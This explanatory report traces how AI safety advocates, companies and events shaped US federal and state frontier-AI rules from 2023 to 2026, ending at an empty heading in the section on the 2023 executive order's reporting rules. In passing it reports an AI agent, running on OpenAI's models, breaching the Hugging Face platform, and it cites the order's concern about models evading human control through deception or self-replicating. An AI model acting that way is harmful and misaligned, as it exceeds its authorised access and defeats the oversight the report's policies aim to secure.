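# What AI safety advocates changed in US federal and state AI policy, 2023–2026

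## What is being explained, and what counts as influence

Between 2023 and 2026, the United States government and several states wrote their first rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI, and President Donald Trump revoked it. The Commerce Department opened an institute to test advanced models and later renamed it. California, New York and Illinois passed laws regulating the companies that build the largest models. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills on the same subject, but none had become law.

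Safety advocates took part in much of this. The term means people and groups outside the AI companies who work on policy mainly because they fear advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They helped draft bills, paid for research and supplied some of the staff. Observers disagree about how much difference they made, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because "making a difference" can mean several things.

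### The outcomes in order

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which among much else directs agencies to write guidelines for testing powerful AI models.
- November 2023: The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of the largest models.
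- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor to SB 1047.
- 19 December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act on condition that legislators rewrite it in a chapter amendment, a later bill that changes a signed law.
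- By mid-2026: Illinois approves SB 315, the only one of the three state laws that makes outside audits compulsory.
- 23 July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act; on the same day Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
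- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes a reworked summary of the FRONTIER Act, and three other House members publish an outline of a SAFE AI Act.

The last three entries are proposals and may change quickly. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could reach a final law. Unpassed bills lapse when the sitting Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats then take over both chambers, but Trump keeps the veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

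*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state bills with international and company frameworks. It finds that the strictest bills failed and that the ones that passed resemble what the leading companies already did. This pattern needs explaining before crediting anyone with the laws. An advocate can call SB 53 a first binding law, while a critic can call it industry practice written into state law. Both descriptions fit the text, so the law's existence shows very little about who shaped it.

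### The terms these laws share

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators use a compute threshold, a cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later substantial modification. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The figure is a total, so a machine performing 10^18 operations per second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach it. CSIS traces the high thresholds in American bills to the 2023 executive order.

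With such a threshold, a company can work out before training whether a law will apply to it, but computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Most of the newer bills therefore add financial thresholds. The FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties on developers with gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act combines a training cost above $100 million with $500 million in yearly earnings from the system.

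A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The FRONTIER Act defines "catastrophic" as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must state how the company decides that a risk is too high, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, what it does after an incident, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Companies wrote such documents before any American law required them, and twenty firms promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether the developer follows its own framework.

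Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gave them 72 hours, full preemption would displace the New York deadline. Floor preemption would keep it because it is stricter, and only states with weaker rules or none would have to meet the federal standard. The FRONTIER Act as introduced barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes Trahan's November summary as a change to floor preemption. Representative Sara Jacobs calls her SAFE AI Act proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*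 (2026). The choice matters to advocates who won state laws because full preemption could displace those laws.

### Who the advocates are

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the main funder. It is a charitable foundation funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology and national security. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that the foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding at the time. It has also funded AI work at the RAND Corporation, an older and much larger policy research institute whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, was CSET's founding director.

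The groups that work on legislation are smaller. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and helps write it, while its author is the legislator who carries it. Encode, which students founded in 2020 as Encode Justice, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on rules for frontier developers, sponsored SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, sponsored SB 1047.

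These advocates have different goals. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Irreplaceable, a group that began a seven-figure campaign the week of AP's report, wants all frontier development to stop. A law that included audits would be a success for the institute, but Irreplaceable might consider it a distraction.

Some cases are also hard to classify. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly supported SB 53 but falls outside the definition because it is a company with products to sell. Yet Moskovitz was a major investor in its first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has fought federal preemption on privacy and civil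 liberties grounds, also fall outside the definition. When such a group and the safety advocates oppose the same clause and it fails, neither can simply claim credit.

The organised opposition includes Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It also includes trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which wants one national set of rules.

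### Four kinds of effect

An actor can affect whether a measure happens, when it happens, what it contains, and whether it lasts. A campaign may do well on one of these and badly on another.

SB 1047 failed on the first count because it did not become law. The RAISE Act did become law, but the amendment moved its start to January 2027, which is an effect on timing. Text needs separate treatment because a count of laws passed would miss changes made while a bill was being drafted. For example, the drafters of SB 53 added a mandatory outside audit in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. The 2023 order listed evasion of human control among the dangers of powerful models, and the origin of that phrase is also a question about text.

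Executive Order 14110 was in force for less than fifteen months before it was revoked in January 2025, but state laws and the FRONTIER Act still use its approach of setting a compute threshold. Durability therefore includes both how long a measure stays in force and how long its ideas last in measures that copy it, though the second is much harder to date.

### With the actor and without

The counterfactual effect of an actor on an outcome is the difference between two probabilities:

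Effect = P(outcome with the actor) − P(outcome without the actor)

An actor's effect on an outcome is the probability of that outcome given what the actor did, minus the probability if the actor had been absent and everyone else had been free to respond to its absence. Nobody can observe the second case, so its probability has to be estimated from a baseline, meaning what ordinary legislative and agency processes would have produced without safety advocates. The effect can be negative if a campaign provokes more resistance than it overcomes.

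A hypothetical case shows why the date matters. A state passes a rule on reporting AI accidents in 2025, after a safety group campaigns for it. The campaign gave the rule an 80% chance of passing by the end of that year, up from 10% without it. Two different assumptions are possible about what legislators would have done next without the campaign.

| Chance that the rule has passed | By end of 2025 | By end of 2027 |
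|---|---|---|
| With the campaign | 80% | 80% |
| Without it, if legislators were already moving that way | 10% | 75% |
| Without it, if nobody else would have taken up the idea | 10% | 10% |

At the end of 2025, the effect is 70 percentage points in both stories, and a press release from that year would read the same in either. In the first story, the effect shrinks to 5 points two years later. The campaign brought coverage forward by roughly two years, which may matter a great deal if a serious accident happens in that time and rather little if none does. In the second story, the effect is still 70 points after two years, because the campaign created a rule that would probably never have existed otherwise.

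When several groups push for the same bill, their estimated influence also depends on whether the "actor" is Encode, a coalition, or safety advocates in general. If either of two groups could have gotten the bill passed alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero even though together they got it passed. If the bill needed both, removing either one would have stopped it, so each has the full effect, and the individual effects add up to twice their combined effect.

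It is hard to know what AI policy would have looked like in this period without safety advocates, because legislators were busy with AI anyway. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA has a reason to make the number look high, and the count covers AI bills in general, not only those on frontier models. Still, a count this large makes it implausible that states would have passed nothing on AI without safety advocates. It doesn't show whether they would have passed anything on catastrophic risk.

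### How much each kind of evidence can bear

Draft comparison, or text tracing, is the best evidence available. If a phrase appears in an advocate's proposal, then in a bill, and in no earlier document, it fairly clearly came from the proposal. But the method can show where words came from without showing who asked for them. The San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, compared New York's chapter amendment with SB 53 and found large sections copied nearly word for word. California's legislature declined to release the correspondence that might have shown who requested that language.

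Dated documents come next, because a cause has to precede its effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were both introduced in the House. The breach may have helped the FRONTIER Act advance, but it cannot have been the bill's origin, because on 4 June Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had already covered the draft the bill grew from. The order of events does not rule out the breach as a cause of the AI Kill Switch Act.

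Participants can explain why people acted as they did, which documents seldom do, but faulty memory and self-interest distort their accounts. These accounts are most credible when they are awkward for the speaker. For example, Andrew Gounardes, the New York state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, gained nothing by admitting to the Public Press that the governor's office insisted on California's approach and that his side could not change its mind.

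Voting records reliably show how legislators voted, but they are poor evidence of why. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove the moratorium on state laws, and a group that large must have had many motives. Spending is the weakest evidence of influence. It shows that someone cared about an outcome and could pay, but the money may have gone to people who already agreed with the donor.

Advocacy groups and their opponents both have reasons to overstate the groups' influence, so their testimony needs particular discounting. The groups report their own successes to donors and recruits, and they know their own meetings far better than anyone else's. Opponents exaggerate because an accusation of hidden control only works if the control was large. Agreement between the two sides that a group was powerful therefore doesn't confirm that it was. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that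 staff with outside funding raised "reasonable concerns" about whom they served, naming Moskovitz. A Washington Examiner article that was otherwise critical of the arrangement cautioned that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views. Some claims of influence are nevertheless true. Newsom claimed in January 2026 that New York had "adopted our approach", and the comparison of texts supports him.

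The press also has interests here. The Public Press traced the New York amendment in an article and blamed industry lobbying for weakening both states' laws. A grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose backers have included Open Philanthropy, supported the reporting, according to a notice on the article. The funding doesn't undermine the textual comparison, which anyone can repeat with the two statutes. The judgement about who was to blame is more exposed to the funders' interests, and the same caution applies to a trade association's estimate of what state laws cost.

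## Four accounts of who shaped American AI policy

Most explanations of how American AI policy came about take one of four forms. On the network account, a well-funded group of safety advocates steered it. On the company account, the leading AI developers shaped the rules to be acceptable to themselves or burdensome to smaller rivals. On the events account, ChatGPT, later models and incidents, foreign laws and existing agency work would have produced much the same policy regardless of who lobbied. On the backlash account, the safety campaigns won little and strengthened their opponents. Several of the best-known statements mix two of these accounts, which makes their claims harder to identify.

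### A funded network

In October 2023, the month Biden signed his order, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon argued that Congress and the agencies had few staff who understood AI, and that Open Philanthropy paid to fill the gap, partly through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks whose experts testified before Congress. The critics Bordelon interviewed feared that lawmakers would prioritize the risk of human extinction over bias, misinformation and privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University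 of California, Berkeley, thought the groups working on those present harms were losing to people who were "so homogenous in their ideology" and much better coordinated.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, explained in a 2024 essay how a small group could have had so much effect. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, published by From the New World, quotes the essay at length. After ChatGPT, Ball wrote, policymakers were sure they had to act but didn't know how, and they turned to the safety groups because "they were the only ones who showed up". He thought this advantage faded in Washington once the Senate held forums with more than 150 people from companies, universities, unions and elsewhere. He thought it lasted in Sacramento, which held no such forums. If Ball is right, safety advocates should have had the most influence where they faced the least competition,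 which is a narrower claim than Bordelon's and easier to check.

Senator Ted Cruz has pressed the charge in letters. In one from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he claimed that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting Biden's order. In another, he extended the charge to a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (summarised in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

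Advocates proudly make a similar causal claim. Encode lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that it "helped pass". It also takes credit for building the coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws, and for a provision in the 2025 defence authorisation act requiring human action by the president to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), the signing concluded a "multi-year campaign of advocacy" led by Senator Wiener and the bill's three sponsors. The group was one of those sponsors, but it fits the definition of a safety advocate poorly, because its director gave more of her statement to CalCompute, the law's plan for public computing power, than to safety.

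Bordelon's critics and Encode agree that organised advocates changed what governments did, but they disagree about how much and whether the change was good. "Helped pass" would be true of a group that raised a bill's chances by five percentage points, while "took over Washington" implies far more influence than that.

The people Bordelon wrote about denied steering anyone. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told him that the foundation played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document complicates this a little. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that it did not expect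 a shared worldview. Even a complete absence of screening would not rule out a weaker form of the network account, because a programme can change policy by increasing the number of people who know about one subject, whatever each of them believes.

### Companies that wrote their own terms

The company account describes two mechanisms, which require different evidence. In the first, companies expect rules and bargain until the rules cost them little. In the second, large companies want regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

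David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put the second version most sharply when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a regulated industry shapes the rules to its own benefit. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many things.

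The economic reasoning behind the charge is that compliance has fixed costs. A rule that costs $1 million a year to meet would take 0.02% of revenue at a company earning $5 billion and 10% at one earning $10 million. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that companies with large legal departments can navigate dozens of state laws while startups cannot, and asks why Anthropic was calling for regulation.

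But the argument works only if the smaller company has to comply. Raji's worry in 2023 was about licensing, which is an obvious barrier to newcomers because a company needs the government's permission to work on advanced AI at all. A law that applies only above a very high compute threshold leaves out most startups. Levine argued to Bordelon that rules on frontier models would put the extra cost on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and so favour everyone else. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, accepts in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the template shared by California and New York "may suit the largest developers", but says the rules still affect startups that build on the largest models. It is unclear how large that indirect cost is, and Engine gives no figure.

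The bargaining version could be true without any plot against startups. Project Liberty, a group that campaigns on technology policy, titled its newsletter on SB 53 *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) and described a year of work to align policymakers, technology executives and safety advocates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such results: lawmakers who know that they are ignorant of a technology ask the dominant companies for expertise, and those companies are "not disinterested". The CSIS comparison also fits this version, since it found that the bills that passed resembled what leading companies already did.

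*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this. The study collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. It looked for "information capture", in which an industry gains control of a decision by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters when comment length was held constant, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control.

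The word "alone" is an important qualifier in that finding, because the study measured what people cited in a public channel. It did not measure whether agencies changed a rule in response, and it could not detect private meetings. Its most useful contribution may be a caution that Tran and colleagues take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, that a match between a rule and a group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The same caution applies when a rule matches what safety advocates wanted.

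Cruz combines the network and company accounts. In remarks released as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he described AI companies that exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the result. He called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture". In his account, the companies use the advocates for their own ends. Bordelon's article lends this some support by documenting Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. But it also reports that these companies, despite their ties to the same funder, disagreed about licensing, which is harder to reconcile with Cruz's account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license advanced developers, while Anthropic's Clark opposed licensing because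 it "looks like picking winners".

### Events and work already under way

Few people argue for the events account, perhaps because it gives nobody credit, but parts of it appear in many places. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy, places Biden's order among initiatives by the European Union, Canada and Australia and describes the United States as joining them. Ball himself recalled policymakers hearing that America was losing a "race to regulate", first to China and then to Europe. On that evidence, some federal action on AI was likely after ChatGPT, even without Open Philanthropy.

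States were already inclined to regulate technology. After the veto of SB 1047, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described California and many other states as "increasingly assertive technology regulators" in recent years. Engine counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in the 2026 session. When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office (2025) highlighted a report from academics and other experts he had convened, and Wiener thanked him for convening them.

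The best objection to this account, also found in Engine's count, is that the ordinary appetite of state legislatures explains much of AI law but may explain little of the part that safety advocates cared about. Legislators introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, and at least a dozen became law, far more than in any other category. Others dealt with faked images, health insurance decisions and surveillance at work. Laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models passed in California, New York and Illinois, and Encode says it helped pass all three. Connecticut also adopted a broader bill with some rules for frontier developers.

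The Trump administration, which had opposed the safety advocates' programme, offers stronger evidence for the events account. A model release seems to have moved the administration towards policies that years of advocacy could not win. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 May that Trump's advisers were "on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies". The administration had been meeting companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised fears of serious cyberattacks. In coverage that Encode posted, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models might go through a process to prove them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

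Two weeks later, Trump had backed off the executive order. Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key part in lobbying him not to sign it, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The shock put testing on the agenda, but powerful people in the industry were still able to delay it. The shock can explain why the government took up testing when it did, but not where the idea came from. Officials in a hurry tend to use proposals that already exist, and safety advocates had been promoting government testing since at least 2023.

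### Campaigns that strengthened their opponents

Anton Leicht stated the backlash account most clearly in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, where he wrote that the veto left the safety coalition with "all the harms of a polarised debate and still no law". In his account, advocates could present safety rules before the SB 1047 fight as common sense that few people opposed. Safety groups were already well organised and their critics were not, so the politics would never be easier. The campaign gave companies, open-source developers and sceptical academics a reason to work together. Leicht expected them to be ready from the start for the next bill, both in California and in other countries.

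Leicht took the argument further in February 2025 in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. He credits the movement with real early successes, above all in Britain, where advocates helped persuade Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to found a testing institute and hold a summit. He thinks they succeeded because politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and welcomed experts who explained it. Two years later, he argues, politicians believed they did understand it, and Republicans associated safety with Biden. He therefore warns against "poisoned wins", laws that give a movement something to show its funders while tying it to unpopular measures. One of his examples is another fight like the one over SB 1047.

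People sympathetic to AI safety have reached a similar verdict for different reasons. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, argues that by working behind closed doors the movement left a vacuum for industry lobbyists and populists to fill. It says that relying on well-connected experts is "not working" and proposes a broad public movement. Leicht rejects that proposal in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* because he fears it would bring more of the same political chaos. Both accounts agree that the movement's opponents gained, but they offer conflicting explanations. Leicht thinks the campaigns were too loud in the wrong places, while the Transformer article argues that they were too quiet.

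Some of Leicht's forecasts now look wrong. He thought the veto had discredited compute thresholds, but the later state laws and the FRONTIER Act all use them. He also warned against another fight in California, and seven months later Newsom signed SB 53. A defender could answer that SB 53 passed because it required much less than the vetoed bill, and that its harm will appear in later elections and in Congress. That answer is reasonable, but it makes Leicht's account harder to test, because any victory can be counted as harmful if the harm may come at any later date.

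### What each account would lead one to expect

| Account | Where the wording comes from | Timing | If safety advocates had been absent | What survives bargaining and a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Advocates' proposals, before any official draft | Measures follow the advocates' campaigns, grants and hires | No rules on catastrophic risk, or rules years later | The core of each law survives bargaining; policy that depends on sympathetic staff goes when they leave |
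| Company | Companies' own policies and lobbying requests | Bills pass once leading developers stop opposing them | Similar light rules, or none where companies wanted none | Whatever leading developers already do, under either party |
| Events | Earlier agency guidance, technical standards and foreign laws | Measures cluster after model releases and incidents, including where no safety group campaigned | Much the same rules, perhaps slightly later | Measures return after a new shock, even under a hostile government |
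| Backlash | Advocates' wording appears in failed bills and seldom in laws | Opponents organise after a prominent safety campaign | Weaker opposition, and perhaps as much law or more | Little, because opponents attack whatever carries the safety label |

Some observations fit more than one account. A law that requires what companies already do supports the company account, unless safety advocates had earlier persuaded the companies to do it. A bill that appears days after an incident may have grown from an earlier draft, as the FRONTIER Act did.

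The most informative cases are those where the accounts lead to opposite predictions. A costly provision that came from advocates and survived the companies' objections would count against the company account. A similar rule from a legislature that no safety group had approached would count against the network account. Evidence that the same opponents had begun organising before SB 1047, for their own reasons, would count against the backlash account.

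### Five points of disagreement

1. Who supplied the wording? Cruz and Encode both trace legal text to advocates, and the company account traces it to industry. Both can be partly right about the same clause, if an advocate wrote it and it entered the law because a company accepted it.

2. Was a process already under way? Newsom's expert group shows how hard this can be to decide. It looks like ordinary government work, but he convened it after vetoing a bill that safety advocates had sponsored, so it cannot simply serve as the baseline without them.

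3. Did funded staff do anything that others in the same posts would not have done? Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for congressional fellows. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who came from CSET, told the Washington Examiner that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to bring AI experts into government. An office without a Horizon fellow might therefore have had a fellow from somewhere else. What matters is whether that person would have given the same advice, and a list of placements cannot show it.

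4. How much survived dilution and reversal? A California Assembly committee analysis lists late amendments to SB 53 that cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The company account treats such cuts as the main event. But if there would have been no law at all without the advocates, a bill can lose most of its force in bargaining and still leave its sponsors with a large effect. Reversal raises a similar difficulty when a new government abolishes a policy and later adopts something close to it.

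5. Would the opposition have organised anyway? Leicht's first essay implies that SB 1047 brought it together. The alternative is that companies with billions of dollars at stake would have entered politics as soon as any serious regulation appeared. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, later added an explanation for why safety advocates in particular became the target. No Republican senator belonged to their movement, so Sacks could attack them without starting a fight inside his own party, as he would have done by dismissing worries about jobs or children. If that is right, some of the hostility would have come however carefully the advocates had behaved.

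### Which accounts can be true together

The mild versions of these accounts are compatible. ChatGPT could have made some kind of AI policy likely, safety advocates could have focused part of it on catastrophic risk, and companies could then have removed the provisions they disliked most. Ball's essay combines the first two steps, and Project Liberty's description of SB 53 combines the last two. Events would then mostly explain when governments acted, advocates would explain some of what governments drafted, and companies would explain how much of it became law.

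The network and backlash accounts are also compatible, and Leicht holds a version of both. Advocates may have gained a great deal in 2023, when few people were paying attention, and then provoked lasting opposition with the bill they backed in 2024. Whether they gained overall depends on how one weighs the early rules against the later obstacles.

Cruz's combination of the network and company accounts is harder to support because it requires advocates and companies to have wanted the same things. It is wrong about any provision that safety groups wrote and leading companies fought. The weaker claim that the two sides bargained is consistent with such fights, which we would expect if they were bargaining.

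The strong versions of these accounts contradict one another when they concern the same outcome at the same date. If the RAISE Act would have passed by December 2025 in much the same form without safety advocates, the advocates did not cause it, even if it contains many of their phrases. They could still have caused Illinois to require audits, so different accounts may be right about different laws.

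## Where the 2023 executive order's rules for large models came from

The most specific claim in the network account concerns Executive Order 14110. Senator Ted Cruz and other critics hold that the RAND Corporation drafted the part of the order that required AI companies to report on their largest models. RAND's staff had publicly proposed much of that content before Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It is harder to establish whether they wrote the reporting rules themselves, and whether officials would have adopted similar rules anyway.

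### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the version a company sold had safeguards.

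Companies had to report on:

- training, both under way and planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- model weights, including who owned and held them and how they were guarded;
- red-team tests, meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws or dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about the results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for self-replication therefore had nothing to report on it.

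A separate clause covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Commerce was supposed to decide which models and clusters were large enough to count. In the meantime, the order set its own thresholds:

- 10^26 operations for models in general;
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
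- for clusters, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster just large enough to meet the order's cluster threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for general models. Real training runs are less efficient, and at a third of that speed it would take about five weeks. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, so it could apply to much smaller developers.

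The rest of section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, bases these rules on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

Section 4.2 did not let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, made it sound stronger in a January 2024 interview, saying that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2024). The order required companies to share their safety test results but set no standard for those results to meet.

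### RAND's proposals, in order

RAND's public proposals grew more precise between March and September 2023. On 8 March, Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, suggested to a Senate committee that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and how its owners used it (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). He gave no threshold at that point and named no legal authority.

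He supplied both six weeks later. On 19 April, he told another Senate panel that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters. When he repeated the idea to a House committee on 22 June, he gave the threshold for training runs as 10^26 operations (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). This may have been mostly a change of units. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the April figure is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations.

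His colleague Jeff Alstott went further in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), presenting six recommendations to senators on 19 September. They included compulsory security for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as several times more than any existing system had used. He also wanted independent assessments of frontier models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and suggested holding back models that failed.

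| Element of section 4.2 | Earlier dated source | What the order did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Matheny, 19 April 2023 | Put Commerce in charge and spelled out what to report |
| 10^26 operations | Matheny, 22 June 2023 | Made it an interim figure that Commerce could change |
| Reports on clusters | Matheny, April (1,000 chips); Alstott, September (10,000 chips) | Measured capacity and network speed instead of counting chips |
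| Security of model weights | Matheny, April, for defence contractors; Alstott, September, for frontier developers | Required reports on security, without a minimum standard |
| Red-team tests | Matheny, June | Required results from tests that companies had run |
| Checks on cloud customers | Executive Order 13984, January 2021; Matheny, April 2023 | Covered foreign customers only |
| 10^23 operations for biological models | None in the four RAND testimonies | |

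Matheny had proposed the same combination of legal authority and subject matter more than six months before the order, and had used the figure of 10^26 four months before it. These are the closest matches, and together they make it likely that the drafters either used RAND's work or drew on the same discussions.

Other parts of the order have different origins. The checks on cloud customers extend an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The interim list of tests resembles the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, which also covered biological risks, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. RAND's testimony does not contain the order's phrase about evading human control, although Matheny asked in June for research on AI agents that would keep to a set of values in all situations.

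The order addressed the general subjects of several of Alstott's recommendations, including DNA synthesis, but Cruz overstated the match when he claimed in his letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, that it "captures all six." Alstott wanted identity checks on anyone running a very large computation, but the order required them only for foreigners. He also wanted mandatory security and independent review before release, while section 4.2 required companies to describe their own security and tests. If RAND did supply a draft that followed Alstott's testimony, someone later removed its most demanding requirements.

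The dates are also consistent with the White House having influenced RAND. Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office before joining RAND. White House staff were working on AI by spring 2023 and could have told former colleagues what they were considering. In that case, some of the testimony would reflect the administration's plans as well as RAND's advice. The four testimonies from RAND also do not show that it was the first to propose reporting thresholds.

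### What Politico reported and how RAND replied

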